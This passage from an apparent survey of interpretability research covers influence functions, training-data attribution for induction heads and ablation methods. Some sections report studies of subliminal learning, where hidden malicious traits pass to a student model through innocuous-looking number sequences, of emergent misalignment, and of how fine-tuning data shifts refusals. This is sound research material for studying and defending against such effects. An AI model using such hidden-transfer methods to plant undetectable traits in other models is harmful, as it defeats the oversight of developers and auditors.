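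Grosse and colleagues note that they searched only part of the training data, considered only the parameters in MLP blocks, and studied models before any fine-tuning into assistants. They add that influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so they may miss abrupt events in training, such as the formation of a circuit. This last limitation is probably the most serious for a question about mechanism.

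#### Procedures or stored answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared questions that asked for facts with questions that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

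For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared in 7% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although the 5 million documents contained answers to some of these questions. Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope problem also tended to influence their answers to slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to solve such problems, in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer the mathematical questions by applying a more general strategy, learned from documents that demonstrate procedures, rather than by retrieving the answers.

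The two accounts here predict different results, unlike those in the case of imitation and planning. If the model had looked up stored answers, documents containing those answers should have ranked high. They did not, which is evidence against a lookup. But Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the 5 million documents they ranked are a small part of the training data, and the relevant ones may be in the rest.

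The evidence for a particular procedure is much weaker, because the model may have learned a different one from the one in the training data. A document that demonstrates the formula for a slope could teach a model to subtract and divide, or it could teach a set of rough rules that give the right digits for common numbers. The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on correct sums, and they learned Clocks, Pizzas and algorithms that nobody has identified.

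#### Text that states a fact and text that helps recall it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) tested whether the training documents that state a fact are also the ones that influence a model to produce it. The study used an 8-billion-parameter model and its training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. It compared a new gradient-based method with BM25, a classic search algorithm that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and doesn't use the model.

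BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that influenced the model, as measured by how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one more training step on a passage.

Many of the influential passages did state the fact. Others made the right answer more likely by strengthening general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for. A model that names the correct city for someone's birthplace may have stored the fact, or it may have picked a likely city based on the person's name. A list of documents that mention the city could fit either explanation. The difference between the passages that state a fact and those that influence its recall shrank as models became larger and trained for longer, so it may be smaller for today's largest models. The test uses one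 extra training step on a finished model, which is closer to the PBRF than to leaving a passage out from the start.

### When the content has nothing to do with it

All of these inferences depend on a relationship between the content of an influential example and how it influences the model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found cases where the two appear to be unrelated.

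Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain number sequences and fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on them. They never gave the student the instruction. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Another teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Its number sequences made some students give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

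Language models that inspected the number sequences could not detect the trait, and models given the sequences in a prompt, rather than trained on them, did not pick it up. Training also mostly failed to transfer the trait when the teacher and student started from different models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues give a theoretical reason, which we can reconstruct for small steps. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, it moves by $\delta_S = \eta J^\top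 J \delta_T$. The two movements are related by

$$\delta_T^\top \delta_S = \eta\,\|J\delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's step, and usually moves partly along it, whatever the inputs are about. If that step increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers will tend to increase the student's preference too. The argument doesn't apply if the student and teacher start from different parameters. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs, so the argument makes the result plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

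The influence formula helps explain this. A training example's text affects the score only through a gradient, and two texts with no words or ideas in common can have gradients that point the same way. An accurate data score could therefore attribute the student's love of owls to the number sequences, even though no one could guess the trait from reading them.

Koh and Liang had already seen something similar in images. They changed a single training photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and this made their dog-versus-fish classifier get a chosen test image wrong in 57% of cases. The small change in pixels produced a large change in the network's internal features for that photograph.

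Subliminal learning needs a teacher closely related to the student. Ordinary web pages rarely meet this condition, but it is common when companies train models on the output of their other models. Subliminal learning doesn't overturn the findings of Ruis and colleagues, whose documents mostly came from people and had an obvious connection to the questions, but it does mean that the connection needs its own evidence. A researcher who read the number sequences would learn nothing about owls, and even a perfect score for each sequence wouldn't show which parameters it changed or how those changes lead the student to answer "owl".

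## Can training data be traced to particular internal parts?

Researchers can apply the influence formula to any number that changes smoothly with a model's parameters. So far they have mostly applied it to the model's output or loss, but they can also apply it to a measure of what one internal part does. The scores then estimate how each training example affected that part. The most thorough test of this idea used the induction head, a part whose function was already well understood.

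### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor", and a page later the word "Dr" appears again. A model that has never seen the name can still predict "Okafor" by copying what followed "Dr" the first time. An induction head is an attention head that does this kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper by some of the researchers who discovered these heads, describes how it works together with a head in an earlier layer:

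1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Okafor" now also carries the information that "Dr" came just before.
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head looks for a position with that information, finds "Okafor", and raises its logit.

A single layer can't do this, because "Okafor" and the second "Dr" share no information until the first head has acted, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

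To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they record how much a head attends to the token that came next in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score.

Induction heads form quite suddenly during training, around the time models get better at in-context learning (using earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones). According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the initial evidence that these heads contribute to this ability came from models with one to three layers and no MLP blocks, where ablating the heads made in-context learning worse. Larger models are more complicated, and in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second kind of induction head that copies whole words instead of single tokens. When they ablated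 the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

### From one head back to its training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to training examples in Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained the four smallest models again, with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they proceeded as follows:

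1. They tracked the heads' induction scores during training and chose the strongest head. Its score rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so they considered only the 1,024,000 examples from that period.
2. They defined a probe, a number for how well the head does its job. On random repeated sequences, the probe $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how much the head's own output raises the logit of the token it should copy.
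3. They calculated the influence of each example $z$ on the probe, using only the head's own parameters $\theta_h$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{probe}}$$

4. They ranked the examples by this score and took the top 100,000, about a tenth of the total.
5. They repeated the training. One run ignored the gradients from the top examples, while another saw an extra copy of them from step 900. In control runs, they did the same with randomly chosen examples.

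Here $H_h$ is an approximate Hessian for the head's parameters alone. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the head. The last step is essential because the formula assumes the model is at a minimum, and after a thousand training steps it is still far from one.

Retraining confirmed the ranking. Without the top-ranked examples, the head formed later or more weakly, and with extra copies of them it formed sooner. Random examples made little difference. The results were similar for the other three models and for previous-token heads. Chen and colleagues present these effects as training curves and don't give a single figure for their size.

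They also ran a stricter control for induction heads, since the method might simply be picking out repetitive text. They inserted other examples containing the same pairs and triples of tokens as the top examples, and also accounted for factors such as subject area. The top examples still had a larger effect.

Many of the top examples were very repetitive all the same. They included XML files with recurring tags, mathematical formulas in LaTeX, database rows, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had another language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text to the training data raised the induction score in all four models:

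| Model size (parameters) | Score with ordinary training | Score with synthetic text added | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

The largest model's score rose only to 0.521 with patterns from its own top examples, which worked less well than those from the smallest model.

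#### No single source

Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads result from the training data as a whole, not from XML and LaTeX in particular, and that the top examples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. Models trained without those examples eventually reached similar induction scores, and the score still rose noticeably when 95% of the examples in the critical period were ignored. This fits with *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), which found that an equation using only batch size and context length predicts when the heads appear, whatever the size of the model.

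Stronger interventions can prevent induction from forming at all, rather than only changing how fast it forms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet that did this in a model with 3 million parameters by changing the weight of selected tokens.

The effect of training examples also depends on when they are used. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports runs that shared initial parameters and data order but gave extra weight to induction examples at different times. Extra weight during the critical period made the heads form sooner, but at other times it could delay or prevent learning. Chen and colleagues found that influential examples from any stage of training worked when inserted in the critical period. This is compatible with the first result, which concerns when the examples are used, not which stage they come from. Together,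 the results suggest that an example's effect on a head depends on the state of the model at the time.

It is also unclear whether the data shape a particular head or induction in general. The top examples for one induction head had roughly ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on non-induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, the intervention lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. The scores therefore seem more useful for identifying data that encourage induction than data that built a given head.

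Chen and colleagues also applied the method to two larger models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. The top-ranked examples again contained repeated structures, such as lists and tables, but retraining was too expensive, so the rankings are unconfirmed.

### Where a head comes from and how it works

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses separate experiments to study which data helped a head form and what the trained network uses that same head for. The retraining runs address the first question. For the second, Chen and colleagues gave the smallest model a random sequence A B C, then some other tokens, then A B again, and measured how far the logit of C fell when they set the head's output to zero.

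Neither experiment can replace the other. The logit of C falls by the same amount whether the head learned to copy by training on XML files or on poems. Knowing only that strings like "AczgAczgAczg" help the head form isn't enough to work out that it matches tokens, because a network could instead continue that string by always copying the token a fixed number of positions back.

Chen and colleagues could connect the two questions because they already knew how induction heads work and built that knowledge into the probe. When they used a probe that measured only where the head attends, not what it copies, the examples it selected had a weaker effect. If researchers misunderstood a head and wrote the wrong probe, the formula would still produce a ranking. Retraining might even confirm that the top examples affect the probe, but it wouldn't reveal that the probe misdescribes the head.

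Chen and colleagues also claim direct causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, because changing the training data strengthened or weakened both together. This is less convincing than the evidence about the heads alone, because repetitive text could strengthen induction heads and separately improve in-context learning through other parts of the model. They acknowledge that such confounders are possible. A better test would be to train a model on the same repetitive text while preventing induction heads from forming.

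Influence scores may still help identify which inputs share a mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on a transformer trained on two modular arithmetic tasks, in which influence scores reflected which circuits different examples relied on. Researchers would still have to find out what each circuit does.

### Tracing a direction instead of a head

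For most behaviours, nobody knows of a responsible head. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, need only a direction in activation space, a vector $v$ such that activations further along it go with more of some concept, such as malice. A probe can supply the direction. So can a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, then

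$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$$

measures how strongly the concept is present, and Kowal and colleagues put this number into the influence formula in place of the output.

Influence scores often favour training examples that share superficial details with the answer. Measuring influence on an internal direction is meant to avoid this. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while influence on the "evil" direction pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

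In their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on different selections, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were.

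Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models less evil, and training only on those examples made them more evil. With insecure code, fine-tuning on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and fine-tuning on only the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher. Kowal and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. These retraining results support the ranking of groups of examples, but not the score of any single example.

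They also derived two cheaper methods by simplifying the formula. The simplest, the Vector Filter, leaves out the gradients and the Hessian and just measures how far each training example's activation lies along the direction:

$$I(z) \approx v \cdot a_\ell(z)$$

The Vector Filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil, but it did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning on all of the data raised a model's capability score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest led to the same capability and an evil score of 0.8.

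The Vector Filter can run before fine-tuning begins and doesn't estimate how training would change any parameter, so its success can't be evidence that it traced how the behaviour formed. The full method estimates how training examples affect the model's activation along the direction, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that activation or, if they do, how they turn it into malicious advice.

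### Two ways to change a refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how training examples change the way a model decides, without first identifying a circuit. They looked at when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refuses a request. From a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the reply "I can't" from these features.

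With a single feature, the formula would have one coefficient,

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's activation on prompt $i$, $y_i$ is the log-probability of "I can't", and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the coefficient small. Habibi and colleagues take one training step on an example and estimate how the coefficients change. A coefficient can change because the step alters the activations ($\Delta X$) or because it alters the tendency to refuse ($\Delta Y$). If the step doubled every activation and left the refusals alone, $w$ would fall by about half when $\lambda$ is small. A new coefficient therefore needn't mean that the model refuses more or less often.

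They examined 200 training examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature responded to requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups. Both kinds of example changed its activation by about the same amount, but the refusals did more to increase the tendency to refuse, so they had a larger effect on the coefficient. Training on a single example could also affect unrelated features. For example, training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted features for ethnic stereotypes and for copyright requests.

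These results describe the fitted formula, which imitates the model poorly. It predicted refusals correctly in 64% to 70% of cases, depending on the set of prompts. On the set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Log-probabilities are never positive and the formula has no constant term, so most of the coefficients may have to be negative just to produce values in the right range. Habibi and colleagues take the negative coefficient of the feature for religious and ethnic groups as a sign that the model often fails to refuse requests involving these groups. Better evidence for this is that the model refused only 32% of the prompts that activated the feature most, compared with 42.9% overall.

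As a practical test, they removed examples that mainly affected unintended features, fine-tuned the model again, and judged its answers to 200 prompts:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review amounts to nine prompts, and the gain from automatic removal is one prompt. Habibi and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't compare their results with those from removing the same number of random examples, and they say such controls are needed. So retraining hasn't yet confirmed the ranking. The method suggests how an example changes the link between features and refusal, but the formula is so inaccurate that this is only a hypothesis about how the model decides.

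### Splitting up a whole training run

All the methods above require a researcher to choose what to trace. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a model's output among every training step, parameter and training example at once.

The idea resembles integrated gradients, but the path is the training run itself, from the initial parameters $\theta_0$ to the final ones $\theta_N$. At each step, the change in the output equals the average gradient along the step multiplied by the movement of the parameters. That movement is a sum of contributions from training examples, plus the effect of weight decay. The output therefore splits into

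$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \psi(s, i, k, x) - R(x)$$

where $\psi(s,i,k,x)$ is the contribution of example $k$ through parameter $i$ at step $s$, and $R(x)$ is the total effect of weight decay. Adding up $\psi$ over steps and parameters gives a data score, and adding it up over steps and examples gives a score for each parameter.

In theory the method divides credit exactly, and with enough computation it reproduced all the decisions of three small networks. But the division doesn't predict how a model would behave if trained without a given example, since redundant documents share the credit even when the model needs only one of them. Eichin and colleagues say they didn't design the method for causal explanation. When they tested its data scores against retraining, the scores did about as well as those from TracIn, an older method that compares gradients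 during training, and slightly worse than those from TRAK. The parameter scores did better, since networks that kept only the highest-scoring parameters remained fairly accurate.

They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 saved versions and simulated batches of training data. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from MLP blocks, and after that attention layers contributed more. This shows when different parts learned, but not which documents they learned from or what they compute.

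Eichin and colleagues' most informative experiment used a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It first memorised the training sums, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on them by about step 800, and only later learned to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The scores suggested that the middle layers had developed a useful way of representing the numbers, and that the first and last layers then adapted to it. To check this, the researchers copied the attention layer and the first MLP layer from the finished network into one with otherwise random parameters. The new network learned to solve unseen sums within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase.

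This is good evidence that the copied layers contain something the rest of the network can build on. It supports the account of how the network learned, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses. Layers from a Clock network and layers from a Pizza network might both give a new network a head start, and telling them apart would require looking more closely at their activations.

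## Why do ablation results depend on what replaces the removed part?

When researchers ablate part of a network, they have to replace its output with some value, because later layers still compute with whatever is in the residual stream. Removing the output entirely is the same as setting it to zero.

### What researchers put in the gap

Write $c(x)$ for a part's activation on prompt $x$, and $r$ for the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, review the methods in use and add one of their own, optimal ablation:

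| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ |
| Mean | $r = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[c(X')]$ |
| Noise | $r = c(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution |
| Resample | $r = c(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ |
| Counterfactual | $r = c(\pi(x))$ |
| Optimal | $r = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, L\big(f(X \text{ with } c \to a),\, f(X)\big)$ |

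Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts for the task, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The researcher picks the prompt $\pi(x)$ to resemble $x$ in everything except the information of interest. Resample and counterfactual ablation both copy a value from another run of the model, and many papers call both resample ablation or activation patching. When researchers use noise, they often add it to the token vectors at the start and let it spread through the network.

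Suppose a part outputs 6 on prompts of type A and 4 on prompts of type B. The two types are equally common, and the rest of the model just adds a fixed amount to whatever the part outputs. On an A prompt, the methods give these results:

| Ablation | Replacement | Fall in the output | Does the part ever output this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | No |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | No |
| Noise | 6 plus noise | 0 on average | Almost never |
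| Resample | 6 or 4, equally likely | 0 or 2, so 1 on average | Yes |
| Counterfactual (a B prompt) | 4 | 2 | Yes, but only on B prompts |
| Optimal (for squared error) | 5 | 1 | No |

The part outputs 6 on A prompts and 4 on B prompts, which is a constant 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal, so most of the fall of 6 comes from losing the constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the signal. Substituting the B value on an A prompt also keeps the constant but reverses the signal, which moves the output twice as far as removing the signal would. Noise only blurs the signal, since a value of 6.1 still indicates an A prompt.

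Using the 6 to judge how much the part helps the model tell A from B would be misleading, as would using the 1 to judge whether the model could do without the part altogether.

#### When later layers do more than add

Real networks do more with a part's output than add to it. Suppose the next layer computes $(c-5)^2$ instead. The result is 1 on both A and B prompts, so the model doesn't use the difference between them. Putting in a B value leaves the output at 1, as it should. But mean ablation lowers the output to 0, and zero ablation raises it to 25. Both effects come from inputs that the next layer never receives in normal use: zero ablation gives it 0, and mean ablation gives it 5, because the average of two normal values may not be a normal value itself.

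Even an ordinary value can be out of place. If a researcher puts a 4 into an A prompt, every other part of the network still behaves as it does on an A prompt. Li and Janson point out that a network's parts largely determine one another's values, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the network would never produce by itself. They therefore don't ask whether a replacement looks normal. They distinguish two ways in which it can harm the model's performance:

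- Deletion: the model loses information about the prompt that it would have used.
- Spoofing: the replacement gives the model false information, so that it treats the prompt as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training data.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on a single part to choose between two labels. If the classifier only lost the part's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, which is a loss of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) on the usual measure. If it instead receives the part's value from an input with the other label, it gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

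### The indirect-object task

The best-studied circuit in any language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They examined GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

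The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Two of the classes are name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which keep the model from repeating the subject, "John".

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They replaced each ablated output with its mean over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have the same structure but no repeated name, so the mean keeps the information that a name should come next and removes the information about which name.

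They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was left:

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's logit difference, its logit for the right name ("Mary") minus its logit for the wrong one ("John"), and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the same difference with everything outside the circuit ablated. A score of 100% means that the two differences are equal. A negative score means that the circuit gives "John" the higher logit, and a score above 100% means that it favors "Mary" by a larger margin than the full model does. The circuit scored 87%.

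#### Six choices

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how far scores like this reflect the circuit and how far they reflect the test. They found that a researcher has to make six choices to define an ablation:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or features | Heads |
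| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, mean, noise or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Overwrite values in a run on the normal prompt, or restore normal values in a run on an altered prompt | Overwrite |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a part such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one part to a later one. Ablating a node changes what all later parts receive from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Researchers can also ablate an entire path from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

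When parts work together, the result depends on whether the experiment overwrites a part in a normal run or restores it in an altered one. If the output needs both of two parts, as in AND, overwriting either one destroys the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either part is enough, as in OR, overwriting only one has no effect, and restoring one brings the output back.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made all six choices in the same way.

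#### How the 87% moves

They then tested the indirect-object circuit again with different choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Use only sentences that begin "John and Mary … John" rather than "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
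| Take the mean over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit much less if they had seen such scores, and might have included different connections.

The result for edges is the biggest problem for the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating all other edges and positions is the test that best fits their hypothesis. The median score in that test was well over 100%. This suggests that the connections outside the circuit together weaken the full model's preference for the right name, an effect the circuit leaves out.

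The effect of the reference set has less to do with the circuit. The original test used about seven reference sentences for each of 15 templates. A mean over so few sentences probably still depends on the particular names in them, which would make it a slightly misleading replacement.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One retrieves whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Under resampling it was 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and pointed to that sport instead. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. These 0% scores are a clear case of spoofing, but they don't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they only wanted to locate where the model looks up the fact.

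#### Averages and percentages

The order in which researchers average and divide sounds like a detail. Take two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. The circuit therefore appears to fall a little short of the full model under the first method and to far exceed it under the second.

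Both figures are averages of 75% and 200%, but they weight the prompts differently. The 89% uses weights of 4 and 0.5, so it mostly reflects the prompt on which the full model had a strong preference. The 137.5% counts both prompts equally, so a prompt on which the full model hardly prefers either name can distort it. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the percentage for that prompt is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

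Neither average describes either prompt, and the same was true of the real data. On the indirect-object task, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average partly because prompts on which it was too strong offset those on which it was too weak. A circuit that captured the model's method should be about equally faithful on all prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuit quality still varies sharply from sample to sample, and that rephrasing the same prompts can lead to a substantially different circuit.

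### A model whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so when two tests disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. These models aren't trained, and the program specifies every step.

One program calculates, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The compiled model has two layers but uses only one attention head, in the second layer. The program uses only the position of each character from what this head receives directly from the input. Information about which characters are x's has to reach the head through the first layer's MLP block.

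The direct connection from the input to the head counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Zero ablation removes the position information, and the head stops working without it. Resampling substitutes a value from another input, which contains the same position information because the third character is in third place whatever the input is, so the output doesn't change. Position is like the constant 5 in the earlier example, which zero ablation removes and resampling keeps.

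This had already distorted an evaluation in which Arthur Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They took the circuit that zero ablation requires as the right answer, but all three methods relied on resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods so that all three worked with edges, then compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires. All three methods now found the right answer, both for this program and for one that reverses a sequence.

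### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how it picks the right name.

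The compiled model proves the point about constant information. Both circuits are correct, and no further experiment could favour one, because the disagreement is over whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

Their other results don't all fit this explanation. The number of reference sentences and the order of averaging affect only how accurately researchers estimate the circuit's performance and how they summarise it, not what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues say that mean ablation and resampling both remove the information that varies between prompts and preserve what stays constant, so with the same reference sentences they should define the same task. Yet the indirect-object circuit scored lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and the sports circuit scored far lower. Those differences must come at least partly from how the replacement values affect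 later layers.

Ablation results disagree for at least two reasons. Sometimes researchers have asked different questions, and the only remedy is to say which question they mean. In other cases they have asked the same question, but one replacement did more unintended damage than another, so it makes sense to look for a better one.

#### Attempts to recommend one method

In an early study, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with resampling, ablating one layer with ablating several, and measuring logit differences with measuring probabilities, according to Miller and colleagues. Zero and noise ablation can both push a network far from its usual activations, which is a reason to prefer values from a matched prompt. Li and Janson list Zhang and Nanda among those who recommend such counterfactual values.

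Matched prompts are easy to write for the indirect-object task, since a researcher only has to change the names. They are much harder to write for broader behaviours, such as giving careful advice, where it isn't clear what the matching prompt would be. By choosing what the two prompts have in common, the researcher also chooses what the ablation removes. The choice of baseline likewise determines the comparison in token attribution.

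Li and Janson wanted a method that doesn't need matched prompts. They ask how well the model could have done on the task without the part. Answering this requires a replacement that contains no information about the current prompt. Many replacements meet this requirement, but some do more damage than others. The extra damage can't be due to the missing information, because every such replacement removes the same information. They therefore choose the constant that does the least damage.

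They prove that no uninformative replacement can do better than the optimal constant. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for those constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the example with 6 and 4, the average squared change in the output over both types of prompt is 26 for zero ablation, 2 for resampling and 1 for the mean, which is also the optimal constant here. The mean is always optimal for squared error if the rest of the network is linear in the part's output and responds to it independently of the part's value. In the version where the next layer computes $(c-5)^2$, the optimal constant is 4 or 6, and the loss is correctly zero because the model doesn't use the difference between A and B.

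For real networks there is no formula for the optimal constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent. They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect-object task:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
| Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median part) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

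For the median part, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation were avoidable. Li and Janson attribute this avoidable damage to spoofing. The ranking of parts also changed, which matters more for explanation because researchers usually select the parts with the highest scores.

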